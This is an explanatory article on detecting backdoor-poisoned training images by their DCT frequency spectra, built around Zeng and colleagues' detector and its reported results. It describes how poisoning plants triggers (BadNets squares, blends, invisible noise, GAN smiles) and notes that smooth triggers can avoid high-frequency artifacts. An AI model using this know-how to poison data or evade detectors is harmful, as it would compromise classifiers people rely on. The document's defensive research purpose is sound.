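# Detecting backdoored training images by their frequency content

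## Backdoored images and image frequencies

A backdoor attack makes an image classifier output a label the attacker chose whenever a picture contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The classifier still labels ordinary pictures correctly. Attackers commonly do this by tampering with the training data. They add the trigger to some of the images and usually change those images' labels to the chosen one, so that the classifier learns to associate the trigger with that label during ordinary training. Anyone who trains a model on pictures from an untrusted source therefore has a reason to check for tampered images first.

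In *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021) proposed detecting backdoored images by their frequency content. Natural images consist mostly of gradual changes in brightness and colour, while the triggers used at the time added abrupt changes from pixel to pixel. In their tests, a detector based on this difference caught an average of 98.5% of backdoored images without access to the attacked model.

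### How poisoned data creates a backdoor

An attacker who can contribute to the training set of a traffic-sign classifier might paste a small white square onto some photographs of stop signs and relabel them as speed-limit signs. These altered images are called poisoned samples. Training adjusts the model to match the labels, and only the white square distinguishes these stop signs from the others, so the model learns to associate the square with "speed limit". Anyone who sticks a white square on a real stop sign can then make the model misread it as a speed-limit sign.

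Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, ran nearly this experiment, using a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note and a dataset of 8,612 images of US traffic signs. Their model classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. They also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note on it, and the model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. On images without the square, the model's average accuracy was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a model trained only on clean images. A user who tested the model on clean images would hardly notice the difference.

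In that study the attacker was a dishonest contractor who trained the whole model, but the backdoor came from altered training data. Someone who only supplies images could therefore plant one too, though with less control. For some of their handwritten-digit models, Gu and colleagues also had to adjust the training settings, which a data supplier could not do.

The poison rate of an attack is *M*/*N*, where *M* is the number of training images the attacker has altered and *N* is the total number of training images. Zeng and colleagues used 10% when they trained backdoored models. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 published defences, found that 1% and 5% were the most common rates. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the model labels correctly. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the attacker's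 target label, and it was 90.3% in the stop-sign case. An attacker wants a high ASR without reducing clean accuracy, and preferably a low poison rate, because a defender then has fewer altered images to find.

Attackers usually relabel the images they poison, but they don't have to. In a clean-label attack, the poisoned images keep their correct labels, so a person who compares images with labels finds no mismatch. According to the US standards institute NIST (2025), clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned samples but assume a more realistic attacker.

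### Spatial frequency and the cosine transform

Spatial frequency describes how quickly brightness changes across an image. A clear sky that pales gradually towards the horizon has low spatial frequency, while a fine checkerboard, in which every pixel differs sharply from its neighbours, has high spatial frequency. An edge, such as the border of a pasted square, contains many frequencies, including high ones, because low frequencies alone change too gradually to go from dark to bright within one pixel.

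The discrete cosine transform (DCT) measures an image's frequency content by rewriting the image as a weighted sum of fixed cosine patterns, which range from completely flat to alternating at almost every pixel. Each weight is called a coefficient, and its size measures how much that pattern's spatial frequency contributes to the image. JPEG compression uses the same transform. *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition* (2020), by Frank and colleagues, used the DCT to tell computer-generated pictures from real ones, and that success inspired the work of Zeng and colleagues.

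For an image with *N*₁ × *N*₂ pixels and brightness *g*(*x*, *y*), the two-dimensional type-II DCT is

$$D(k_x,k_y)=w_{N_1}(k_x)\,w_{N_2}(k_y)\sum_{x=0}^{N_1-1}\sum_{y=0}^{N_2-1} g(x,y)\cos\!\left[\frac{\pi}{N_1}\left(x+\tfrac12\right)k_x\right]\cos\!\left[\frac{\pi}{N_2}\left(y+\tfrac12\right)k_y\right]$$

$$w_N(0)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}},\qquad w_N(k)=\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}}\ \text{ for } k\ge 1.$$

*k*ₓ runs from 0 to *N*₁ − 1 and is the number of half-waves in a cosine pattern across the width of the image; *k*ᵧ is the equivalent for the height. For each pair, the formula multiplies the image by the pattern, pixel by pixel, and adds up the products. The total is large when the image and the pattern rise and fall together. A colour image has one grid of coefficients for each colour channel.

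The weights *w* make the transform orthonormal, so the squared coefficients have the same sum as the squared pixel values, and the inverse transform recovers the image exactly. The appendix of Zeng and colleagues instead gives √(1/4*N*) and √(1/2*N*), which are half as large. The Python library SciPy uses those weights but also multiplies each sum by 2, a factor the appendix omits. Taken literally, the appendix's formula makes every coefficient a quarter of its orthonormal value, which changes the scale of a spectrum but not its shape.

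A row of four pixels is enough to show what the transform does. The two rows below contain the same brightness values, arranged as a ramp in the first and a zigzag in the second.

| Pixel values | *k* = 0 | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5.00 | −2.23 | 0.00 | −0.16 |
| 3, 1, 4, 2 | 5.00 | −0.16 | 0.00 | 2.23 |

The coefficient at *k* = 0 depends only on the average brightness, so it stays the same. Nearly all the remaining weight moves from the slowest wave to the fastest one. (A minus sign only means that the wave starts dark instead of bright.)

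In two dimensions, the coefficients form a grid the same size as the image, with the constant term in the upper left corner. Horizontal frequency increases to the right and vertical frequency increases downwards, according to documentation from MathWorks, the maker of MATLAB. Low frequencies are therefore at the top left, and the patterns that vary fastest in both directions are at the bottom right. Thin vertical stripes vary quickly from left to right and not at all from top to bottom, so their weight falls at the top right. A high-frequency artifact is extra weight on the rapidly varying patterns, caused by a trigger or by the way the attacker inserted it.

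### Inspecting the image instead of the model

Most methods for finding poisoned samples need a trained model. A backdoor tends to leave traces in a neural network's activations, the intermediate values that each layer produces when the network processes an image. In their traffic-sign models, Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that became active only when the trigger was present. A defender can therefore train a model on the suspect data, pass every training image through it, and look for images whose activations differ from the rest. Activation Clustering, one of the methods NIST describes, groups images by their activations in the hope that the poisoned ones form their own cluster. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, lists detectors that use other signals from a model, such as the training loss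 on each sample or whether a prediction stays stable when the model changes.

Such methods have the advantage of being based on the effect of the backdoor itself, but the defender must first train a model on data that may be poisoned. NIST adds that cleaning a training set works better when the attacker controls a relatively large fraction of it, and less well against stealthy attacks.

The DCT detector, a classifier that Zeng and colleagues built, takes the DCT of one image and labels that image clean or backdoored. It is model-agnostic, since it uses no activations or predictions and requires no knowledge of the model being trained. A defender can therefore screen a dataset once, before training starts, and use it for any number of models. The detector doesn't use class labels either, so a clean-label attacker gains no advantage merely by leaving the labels correct. Few defences work this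 early. In the review by Abad and colleagues, nearly 60% of methods acted on a finished model, while pre-training methods and hybrids of several stages made up less than 5%.

The same classifier can also screen images as they reach a deployed model. This matters when the attacker planted the backdoor by editing the model's weights directly, because the training set then contains no backdoored images. Zeng and colleagues propose both uses but emphasise the second more, and Wu and colleagues list the detector only among defences for deployed models.

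Because the detector examines only the image, it cannot test whether a pattern influences any model. It may therefore flag a harmless picture with unusual fine detail, or miss a trigger without high frequencies. The detector is "model-agnostic", but it must still be trained on images known to be clean to establish what ordinary images look like, so a defender who has only the suspect dataset cannot build it as its designers did. In their main tests, Zeng and colleagues assume full access to a clean dataset that resembles the images to be screened. Abad and colleagues describe a clean holdout set as a standard assumption in this field, but they consider access to clean training data unrealistic for models that circulate through public repositories.

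"Spectral signatures", a detection method from 2018, takes its name from the singular vectors of a matrix of activations and does not analyze image frequencies. Other research studies the frequency content of training gradients or of the mapping from inputs to outputs; *ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example for language models. This research finds that backdoors tend towards low frequencies in those gradients or mappings, which does not contradict the presence of high-frequency artifacts in the pixels of backdoored images.

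### How to score a detector

The detection rate is the share of backdoored images that the detector flags. Zeng and colleagues call it BDR, and others call it the true positive rate (TPR) or recall. The rate means little on its own, since a detector that flags every image reaches 100%. Its counterpart is the false positive rate (FPR), the share of clean images that the detector flags.

Detector accuracy is the share of all images, clean and backdoored, that the detector classifies correctly. Zeng and colleagues abbreviate it as ACC, and they use the same letters for the clean accuracy of a backdoored model, which is a different quantity. They report detector accuracy and detection rate but no false positive rate. Because half of the images in their test sets are clean and half are backdoored, a reader can work it out:

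$$\text{FPR}=1+\text{detection rate}-2\times\text{accuracy}.$$

A detector with 90% accuracy and a 95% detection rate on such a test set, for example, wrongly flags 15% of clean images.

Precision is the share of flagged images that really are backdoored. Unlike the detection rate and the FPR, it depends heavily on how many poisoned samples there are to find. Consider a detector with a 95% detection rate and a 5% FPR, applied to 50,000 images:

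| Share poisoned | Poisoned images flagged | Clean images flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23,750 | 1,250 | 95% |
| 10% | 4,750 | 2,250 | 68% |
| 1% | 475 | 2,475 | 16% |

Accuracy is 95% in every row, but at a poison rate of 1%, a defender who deletes every flagged image discards about five clean images for each poisoned one. That may be tolerable when clean data is plentiful, but this many false positives are a serious burden if a person has to inspect each flagged image. Results from a balanced test set give little indication of this problem unless one also looks at the FPR.

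All of these figures depend on a threshold. Many detectors give each image a score and flag those above the threshold, so lowering it catches more poisoned images but also flags more clean ones. The AUROC, the area under the curve of detection rate against FPR, covers every possible threshold and so doesn't depend on choosing one. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned image scores above a randomly chosen clean one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a value well below 0.5 means that the detector tends to rank clean images as more suspicious. A detector with a high AUROC can still have a poor detection rate at the very low FPR that a defender of a large dataset would need.

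### The image collections

Five datasets recur in the experiments. The image counts for the first four are those of Zeng and colleagues.

- CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs, 32 × 32 pixels, of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing.
- GTSRB, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Dataset, supplied 35,288 clean training images and 12,630 test images.
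- TSRD, a Chinese traffic sign database, supplied 4,170 images, too few to train a satisfactory sign classifier, so it served only for testing.
- PubFig consists of photographs of public figures' faces, used at 224 × 224 pixels, with 11,070 clean images for training and 1,384 for testing.
- ImageNet-100 is a selection of 100 classes from ImageNet-1K, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

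## Measured spectra of clean and triggered images

The DCT detector is based on a comparison of the average spectra of clean and triggered images. Vision researchers had measured the spectra of ordinary photographs long before anyone worked on backdoors.

### The spectrum of a natural image

Burton and Moorhead (1987), in *Color and spatial structure in natural scenes*, digitized colour records of terrain and found that amplitude falls roughly as the reciprocal of spatial frequency. A pattern with eight times as many waves across the picture therefore has about one eighth of the amplitude and, because power is the square of amplitude, about one sixty-fourth of the power.

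Zeng and colleagues cite this study and a 1992 study by Tolhurst, Tadmor and Chao for the rule that average spectra of natural images follow a 1/*f*^α curve, where *f* is frequency and α is about 2 for power. DCT coefficients are amplitudes, so their typical size falls roughly as 1/*f*. The exponent varies between image collections. Tolhurst and colleagues put it at about 1.2 for amplitude, which corresponds to 2.4 for power.

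The main reason for the decline is that neighbouring pixels usually show the same surface and so have similar values. Burton and Moorhead found that a one-step autoregressive model describes the correlations in their scenes. In such a model, each pixel's deviation from the average brightness equals its neighbour's deviation times a factor ρ, plus an independent random change. Along a row of pixels, the power spectrum of this model is

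$$S(\omega)=\frac{\sigma^2}{1-2\rho\cos\omega+\rho^2},$$

where σ² is the variance of the random changes and ω runs from 0 for the slowest variation to π for the fastest. The slowest variation has ((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ))² times the power of the fastest. This ratio is 1,521 if the correlation ρ between neighbours is 0.95, but only 9 if it is 0.5. Without any correlation the spectrum is flat. When ρ is close to 1, the curve falls approximately as 1/ω² over much of its range, in agreement with the measured rule.

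Real surfaces also have edges, usually abrupt ones, which require high-frequency cosine patterns. Edges take up a small part of most pictures, so these patterns receive only a small weight.

Researchers have disagreed about how these ingredients produce the curve. *Occlusions contribute to scaling in natural images* (2001) describes two explanations. The first attributes the curve to edges, since the power spectrum of a single brightness edge already falls as 1/*f*². The second treats an image as a collage of uniform regions whose sizes follow a power law. The paper defends the first explanation against a published counterexample and shows that it works for a wide variety of region sizes. It argues that a uniform region's power spectrum is flat at frequencies too low to resolve the region's shape, and falls with a slope of −3 on logarithmic axes at higher frequencies. The slope for the whole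 image at any frequency is a weighted mean of the slopes of its regions, so a mixture of large and small objects gives a value between 0 and −3.

### The eight triggers

Zeng and colleagues chose eight triggers to represent the two main approaches of the time, which were inserting a visible pattern, often an everyday object, and making a change too slight for people to notice. The table uses their names for the triggers.

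| Trigger | What the attacker adds | Extent | Average spectra for |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | A white square | Small patch | CIFAR-10, PubFig |
| Troj-SQ | A square pattern from a 2018 "trojaning" attack | Small patch | CIFAR-10, PubFig |
| Nature | A natural picture with recognizable content | Small patch | CIFAR-10, PubFig |
| ℓ₀ inv | A hidden change to a limited number of pixels | Local | CIFAR-10 |
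| ℓ₂ inv | An invisible change of limited total size | Whole image | CIFAR-10 |
| Troj-WM | A watermark from the same 2018 attack | Large area | CIFAR-10, PubFig |
| Blend | A faint Hello Kitty picture | Whole image | CIFAR-10, PubFig |
| GAN-Tri | An artificial facial feature, such as a smile | Face | PubFig |

The ℓ₀ and ℓ₂ norms are two ways of measuring a change. The ℓ₀ norm counts the altered pixel values, so a pattern with a small ℓ₀ norm can still alter a few values greatly. The ℓ₂ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared alterations, so a pattern with a small ℓ₂ norm can alter every pixel value slightly. The attacker limits one of these norms and searches for the most effective pattern within that limit.

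GAN-Tri is named after generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network learns to produce realistic pictures by competing against a second that tries to distinguish them from real ones. Zeng and colleagues left it out for CIFAR-10 because 32 × 32 images are too small for a GAN to generate an effective trigger. They left out the two norm-limited triggers for PubFig because they followed the settings of the original attack, which used small images.

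### The averaged spectra

Zeng and colleagues computed DCT spectra for 10,000 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images and 1,000 from PubFig, and averaged them position by position. They did this for the clean images and again for images with each trigger, and drew each average as a heatmap.

In the clean averages, low frequencies contributed most, and contributions decreased gradually towards the bottom right, as the 1/*f*^α rule predicts. The averages for each trigger contained strong high-frequency components. The same pattern appeared in the two traffic-sign collections, for which the researchers averaged 10,000 GTSRB images and all 4,170 TSRD images. The clean and triggered images came from the same collections, so a difference in subject matter is unlikely to explain the gap.

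The paper shows this evidence as heatmaps. It doesn't give numbers for the amount of high-frequency energy or for how much individual images vary around each average. For PubFig, the researchers also clipped the values to a range from 1.5 to 4.5 and applied an exponential function to make the differences easier to see, so the colours in those heatmaps are a poor guide to proportions.

*CLEANN* (2020), an earlier paper on defending neural networks on embedded devices, found a similar pattern. It maps the average DCT magnitudes of triggered images divided by those of clean images. In the red, green and blue channels, triggered images had much larger components at high frequencies. Dividing is sensible because clean images have such small high-frequency components that a large relative increase can be hard to see on an absolute scale. However, a large ratio may correspond to a very slight change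 in the picture.

### Why a small change can alter many coefficients

A row of eight pixels is enough to reproduce the effect. The clean row is a ramp from 0.1 to 0.8 in steps of 0.1, where 0 is black and 1 is white. The second row is the same ramp with the fourth pixel 0.5 brighter, like a trigger one pixel wide. The third row is the ramp plus 0.25 times the slowest cosine pattern. Both changes have a total energy of 0.25, measured as the sum of the squared pixel changes.

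The table lists the orthonormal DCT coefficients of each row. The last column is the energy in the four fastest patterns, *k* = 4 to *k* = 7, which is the sum of their squared coefficients.

| Row | *k* = 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Energy, *k* = 4–7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp | 1.273 | −0.644 | 0 | −0.067 | 0 | −0.020 | 0 | −0.005 | 0.0004 |
| Ramp with bright pixel | 1.450 | −0.595 | −0.231 | −0.206 | 0.177 | 0.188 | −0.096 | −0.250 | 0.1383 |
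| Ramp with slow cosine | 1.273 | −0.144 | 0 | −0.067 | 0 | −0.020 | 0 | −0.005 | 0.0004 |

The bright pixel increases the high-frequency energy more than 300-fold. The slow cosine changes only the coefficient at *k* = 1 and leaves the high-frequency energy unchanged. With the cosine added, the row brightens from 0.35 to 0.56 instead of from 0.1 to 0.8. A trigger can therefore substantially change an image without any high-frequency artifact, and Zeng and colleagues later built their smooth trigger on this principle.

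The DCT formula shows why the single pixel affects so many coefficients. If a pixel at position *x* becomes brighter by *h*, the coefficient at each *k* ≥ 1 changes by

$$h\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}}\cos\!\left[\frac{\pi}{N}\left(x+\tfrac12\right)k\right].$$

The cosine fluctuates between −1 and 1 but doesn't shrink as *k* grows. Fast patterns therefore receive about as much of the change as slow ones, although they have very little weight in a natural image.

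### Small patches

Zeng and colleagues explain the artifacts of the small patches by this same trade-off, in which a pattern that is compact in space has to be broad in frequency. A white square a few pixels wide is less extreme than a single pixel, because its spectrum is nearly flat only up to the frequency at which half a wavelength is about the square's width, and declines beyond that. The spectra of natural images already decline steeply where the square's is flat, so the square adds little to their slow variation and proportionally much more to the faster patterns.

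The researchers write a patched image as

$$p=T+\text{mask}\times\text{orig},$$

where *T* is the trigger on an otherwise empty image, *orig* is the original picture, and the mask is 0 under the trigger and 1 elsewhere. The DCT is linear, meaning that the transform of a sum is the sum of the transforms. The spectrum of *p* is thus exactly the spectrum of the trigger plus that of the masked original.

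The masked original has a black hole with sharp borders. If the trigger has the same brightness as the pixels it replaces, its edges and the hole's edges cancel out. A white square on the white lettering of a stop sign would leave almost no artifact, while the same square on the red background would leave a clear one. The strength of the artifact thus depends on both the patch and its location, and averaging over thousands of images hides this variation.

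### Watermarks and blended pictures

Large triggers need a different explanation because they are not compact in space. For Troj-WM, the attacker adds the watermark to the picture, *p* = *T* + *orig*, which also adds the watermark's full spectrum. Zeng and colleagues point out that the watermark has little correlation with the pixels around it. Its strokes don't follow the objects in the photograph, and each one adds edges.

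They give a similar explanation for Blend: mixing two unrelated images can increase the variation between neighbouring pixels. This is probably incomplete. Suppose that the attacker gives the added picture a weight *a* and dims the original to a weight of 1 − *a*. Averaged over many unrelated originals, the power at each frequency is approximately

$$(1-a)^2S+a^2S_T,$$

where *S* is the average power of the clean images at that frequency and *S_T* is the power of the added picture. If both follow the same 1/*f*² curve, the blend follows it too and is merely fainter. The correlation between neighbouring pixels then stays the same as well. Blending weakens it only if the added picture has a weaker correlation than the originals.

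With *a* = 0.2, the blend has more power than the clean average only at frequencies where *S_T* is more than nine times *S*. A Hello Kitty picture could plausibly meet this condition at high frequencies, because a cartoon has hard outlines between areas of flat colour. An attacker who adds the faint picture without dimming the original would raise the power at every frequency where the picture has any. Sums that exceed the maximum brightness must also be cut off or rescaled, and cutting them off creates further abrupt changes. These explanations all depend on the picture chosen or how the attacker inserts it, so a soft, out-of-focus photograph might produce a much weaker artifact than the cartoon did.

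### Invisible noise

The ℓ₂ inv trigger is too faint to see, but Zeng and colleagues describe it as an intrinsically high-frequency perturbation. Searching for an effective pattern using a network's gradients, which indicate how each pixel should change, often produces such perturbations. When the researchers designed their own trigger, they found that following the gradients caused "local impulses", isolated spikes like the bright pixel in the example above.

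Even very faint noise can stand out in this part of the spectrum. If each pixel receives an independent random change, an orthonormal DCT spreads the energy of these changes evenly over all coefficients. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 is about 2.5 steps on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255, which few people would notice. Adding it to the eight-pixel ramp would increase the energy of the four fastest patterns by 0.0004 on average, doubling it. The row's total energy of 2.04 would increase by only 0.0008.

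People notice the content of an image, which is mostly in its low frequencies. Images have little energy at high frequencies, so a faint change there can be easy to measure even when it is hard to see.

### Are the traces of a GAN inevitable?

The artifacts of GAN-Tri come from the GAN that generated the smile, so an ordinary photograph of a smiling person would not have them. A GAN typically starts with a small array of numbers and repeatedly enlarges it to the size of the picture. Each enlargement, called upsampling, fills in values between the existing ones. Zeng and colleagues, citing *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition*, call the resulting high-frequency artifacts "inevitable".

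The cited study supports a link to upsampling. Frank and colleagues averaged the spectra of 10,000 images from each of several GANs and found grid-like patterns that were absent from real images. They then trained three versions of one generator, StyleGAN, on photographs of bedrooms. A linear classifier using only the DCT distinguished generated from real images with 98.24% accuracy when the generator used the simplest upsampling method, which copies the nearest pixel. Accuracy fell to 85.96% and 84.20% with two progressively smoother filters, so better upsampling weakened the traces but did not remove them.

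Later work shows that a small change to the generator can remove the most obvious trace. In *A Closer Look at Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies for CNN-generated Images Detection*, Chandrasegaran, Tran and Cheung (2021) changed only the last upsampling step of four types of GAN. Many generators insert zeros at this step, so the row 1, 2, 3, 4 becomes 1, 0, 2, 0, 3, 0, 4, 0, and a learned filter then has to smooth out the gaps. Inserting zeros copies the low-frequency part of the spectrum into the high frequencies, and any incomplete smoothing leaves an excess there. The researchers chose the last step because earlier ones produce smaller images, which cannot represent the highest frequencies of the final picture.

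Every generator that kept zero insertion in the last step showed the high-frequency discrepancy. When Chandrasegaran and colleagues replaced zero insertion with interpolation, which fills the gaps with copies or averages of nearby values, 22 of 24 configurations avoided the discrepancy. An existing detector based on how spectra decline at high frequencies also failed to detect the images. The researchers judged the match by looking at average curves for 4,000 images, so less obvious differences may have remained.

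In *On the Frequency Bias of Generative Models*, Schwarz, Liao and Geiger (2021) found that in small reconstruction tasks, their generator learned to compensate for the artifacts of zero insertion once they added a penalty for errors in the spectrum. In full GAN training, however, no method they tested removed the discrepancies completely, and generated images were still easy to identify from their spectrum alone. They also found that interpolation can cause the opposite problem by biasing a generator towards too little high-frequency content. This bias is stronger when interpolation averages pixels than when it copies them.

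Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection*, extended the comparison to newer types of generator. They also found that some produce too much high-frequency energy and others too little. But the same small rise in power appeared at the very highest frequencies, where the power of real photographs continues to decline. It occurred in images from GANs, diffusion models (which generate pictures by gradually removing noise) and autoregressive models (which build them piece by piece).

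Li and colleagues attribute this rise to activation functions, the nonlinear operations that a network applies between its layers. A linear filter can only strengthen or weaken frequencies that are already present, but a nonlinear operation creates new ones. Squaring a cosine wave, for example, produces a wave of twice the frequency:

$$\cos^2(kt)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cos(2kt).$$

Repeating this over many layers can carry energy to the end of the spectrum. In a controlled test, the researchers removed the nonlinear operations from one image decoder, and the rise almost disappeared. It also became much weaker when they replaced the trained weights with random ones.

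It is therefore too strong to call excess high-frequency energy inevitable. The narrower claim that current generators leave some measurable trace is better supported. This matters for a trigger like GAN-Tri because an attacker could choose a generator whose images have less high-frequency content than real photographs, and a detector that had learned to look only for an excess might miss them.

Spectral peaks typical of generated images don't prove an attack. In *Beyond Spectral Peaks*, Mandelli, Vila-Portela and colleagues (2025) passed real photographs through the encoder and decoder of an image generator, which left their content almost unchanged. The average spectrum of the resulting images contained these peaks. A harmless photo filter that uses a generative model could have the same effect on clean training data.

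### Differences between averages and between images

Averaging over thousands of images can reveal a difference that is far too small to classify individual images reliably. Suppose the high-frequency energy of clean images follows a normal distribution, and a trigger shifts it upwards by 0.2 standard deviations. With 10,000 images in each group, the two averages would differ by about 14 standard errors, far more than chance could plausibly explain. But the best possible threshold would classify only 54% of single images correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. A heatmap of averages looks much the same whether the energies of individual clean and triggered images overlap this heavily or not at all.

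Clean images vary widely in frequency content. *Image statistics substantiate Gaudí's naturalistic design principles* (2025) reports the exponent that describes how quickly amplitude falls with frequency in photographs of buildings. For contemporary buildings, the average exponent was 1.50 in photographs without trees and 1.22 in photographs with them. A lower exponent means relatively more fine detail. If two images with these exponents have the same amplitude at a low frequency, the one with trees has about 2.2 times the other's amplitude at a frequency sixteen times as high.

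Individual scenes can differ much more than these averages do. *Photoreceptor-specific scene statistics reveal melanopic structure in natural environments* (2026) reports exponents from 0.20 to 1.74. The same calculation gives about a 70-fold difference between the two extremes. These exponents are for light weighted by the sensitivity of melanopsin, a retinal pigment, so they may not apply exactly to ordinary colour channels. But they suggest that a clean picture of dense foliage could contain more high-frequency energy than a triggered picture of open sky.

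Other harmless features also add high-frequency energy, including the thin, sharp-edged strokes of printed text. Sensor noise, which is strongest in photographs taken in poor light, varies almost independently from pixel to pixel and so resembles the faint noise of an invisible trigger. A detector that measured only the total high-frequency energy would flag many such images. To do better, it has to use how this energy is distributed over the coefficients, but the averages don't show whether that distribution is consistent enough from image to image for detection.

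Two sets of images can also have the same average spectrum and still be easy to tell apart. If a trigger set one coefficient to exactly the clean average in every image, the mean would not change, but the coefficient would vary widely among clean images and be constant among triggered ones. Averages also discard any relationship between coefficients, such as two that always rise together when a particular pattern is present. When attackers defend a new trigger by showing that its mean spectrum matches that of clean images, this is therefore only limited evidence that the trigger is hard to detect.

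When Frank and colleagues generated bedroom images with the smoothest upsampling filter, the average spectrum had fewer visible artifacts. A small convolutional network, which can combine coefficients in more complex ways than a linear classifier, still separated generated from real images with 100% accuracy.

A detector may rely very little on a feature even when it is obvious in the average spectrum. Mandelli and colleagues found pronounced peaks at regular intervals in the spectra of images from recent generators. They erased these peaks and reran five existing neural-network detectors. One detector lost roughly half of its detection rate on average. For the other four, the average loss was at most 11% when the researchers removed one set of peaks and at most 26% when they removed a denser set. A simple detector that measured only the peaks lost 83%, which confirms that the erasure had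 worked. Most of the neural networks had evidently learned to use other features.

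## The DCT detector and its tests on unseen triggers

Triggers leave high-frequency artifacts that are visible in average spectra. Zeng and colleagues trained a classifier to test whether it could recognize these artifacts in single images. They gave it no examples of the attacker's trigger, because a defender usually has none. Instead, they trained it on clean images and on clean images that they had altered themselves.

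### Training without real triggers

The researchers took the full clean training set of each collection and added an equal number of altered images, for a total of 100,000 training images for CIFAR-10, 70,576 for GTSRB and 22,140 for PubFig. They used five random manipulations to make the altered images. The last column of the table lists the test triggers that each manipulation most resembles. The resemblance is loose, except for the white block and the blend.

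| Manipulation | What it does to a clean image | Similar test triggers |
|---|---|---|
| White block | Pastes a white rectangle of random size at a random place | BadNets |
| Coloured block | Pastes a rectangle of random size and pixel value at a random place | Troj-SQ, Nature, ℓ₀ inv |
| Gaussian noise | Adds a random change to the pixels | ℓ₂ inv |
| Shadow | Draws a shadow of random shape across the image | Troj-WM |
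| Blend | Adds a faint copy of another image from the same dataset | Blend |

The researchers next computed the DCT of every clean and altered image, then trained a binary classifier to tell the two groups apart by their grids of coefficients.

The detector for the 32-pixel images of CIFAR-10 and GTSRB is a small convolutional neural network (CNN), which slides small filters over a grid and passes the results to further layers of filters. It has six layers of 3 × 3 filters, with 32 filters in each of the first two layers, 64 in the next two and 128 in the last two. After every second layer, the network keeps only the largest value in each 2 × 2 block, so the grid shrinks from 32 × 32 to 4 × 4 by the end. A final layer weighs the remaining 2,048 values and produces one score for "clean" and one for "backdoored".

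A linear model, which computes a weighted sum of each image's 150,528 coefficients, was enough for the 224-pixel PubFig images. Because it has almost seven times as many inputs as there were training images, it could fit nearly any labelling of the training set, so only its results on new images are informative.

### What the detector still assumes

Zeng and colleagues call the detector model-agnostic, and also attack-agnostic because they built it with "zero prior knowledge of the trigger pattern". None of the test triggers appeared in the training data.

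The detector is "attack-agnostic" about the trigger pattern but less so about the method of attack. The researchers chose the five manipulations because these "follow the same general methodology as the backdoor attacks", so the detector can be trained without knowing which square an attacker will paste or which picture an attacker will blend in. But its training relies on the attacker pasting, overlaying or blending something, or adding noise, and on this leaving artifacts like those of the five manipulations. None of the five resembles an attack that bends the image slightly without adding anything to it.

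Researchers who look for defects or other anomalies in images have the same problem, because they also often train on artificial examples. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) reports that such training works only if the artificial changes match the process behind the real anomalies, and that a mismatch can make detection worse. According to *Self-Tuning Self-Supervised Image Anomaly Detection* (2023), the settings of these changes also determine whether the method succeeds, and there is no simple way to choose them without labelled anomalies. For the DCT detector, these settings include the block sizes, the noise strength and the weight of the blended image, but the detector's paper gives no numbers for them.

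The training labels mark every noisy or shadowed copy as "backdoored", although ordinary photographs can also be grainy or contain hard-edged shadows. The detector can learn to accept such photographs only if the clean training images include enough of them. This is one reason the clean data has to resemble the images the defender wants to screen.

The test triggers also vary in how new they were to the detector. The white square of BadNets may closely resemble some of the training data, since a white rectangle of random size can be nearly square. Zeng and colleagues note only that the random changes differ from the tested triggers in shape and values. The artificial smile of GAN-Tri resembles none of the five manipulations, so it is a more demanding test of whether the detector generalizes.

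### Results on three datasets

Zeng and colleagues tested each trigger separately. Each test used 20,000 images from CIFAR-10, 25,260 from GTSRB or 2,768 from PubFig, half of them clean and half carrying the trigger. The table gives the detection rate, with detector accuracy in brackets, both in per cent.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | PubFig |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 90.50 (94.10) | 92.55 (90.23) | 96.94 (97.74) |
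| Troj-WM | 99.99 (98.85) | 100 (93.96) | 100 (99.29) |
| Troj-SQ | 99.82 (98.76) | 99.94 (93.93) | 100 (99.29) |
| Nature | 99.61 (98.66) | 95.00 (91.46) | 100 (99.29) |
| Blend | 96.30 (97.00) | 99.43 (93.67) | 100 (99.29) |
| ℓ₂ inv | 99.99 (98.85) | 100 (93.96) | – |
| ℓ₀ inv | 100 (98.86) | 99.94 (93.93) | – |
| GAN-Tri | – | – | 100 (93.96) |

The abstract's figure of 98.5% is the mean of the 20 detection rates in this table. Each combination of dataset and trigger counts equally in that mean, even though a CIFAR-10 test contains about seven times as many images as a PubFig test. The mean accuracy over the same 20 tests is lower, at 96.25%.

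Fifteen of the 20 detection rates are above 99%, but a few weaker results pull the mean below the typical rate. The lowest rate in every dataset is for BadNets. On CIFAR-10, the detector missed 950 of the 10,000 images with the white square, which is surprising because its training included white rectangles. Some of the squares may have covered bright areas, where they leave almost no artifact, but Zeng and colleagues don't describe the missed images.

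### The false positive rate

On a balanced test, accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of clean images that the detector accepts (1 − FPR). The unreported FPR is therefore 1 + detection rate − 2 × accuracy.

For BadNets on CIFAR-10, the FPR is 1 + 0.9050 − 2 × 0.9410 = 0.023, or 2.3%. The other six CIFAR-10 triggers give the same result to within 0.02 percentage points, as expected, because the detector and the clean half of the test stay the same. All seven GTSRB triggers give 12.1%, so the detector flags about one in eight clean traffic signs. The average detection rates don't show this fivefold difference, since they are almost equal on the two datasets, at 98.0% and 98.1%. The researchers don't explain why the FPR is so much higher on GTSRB.

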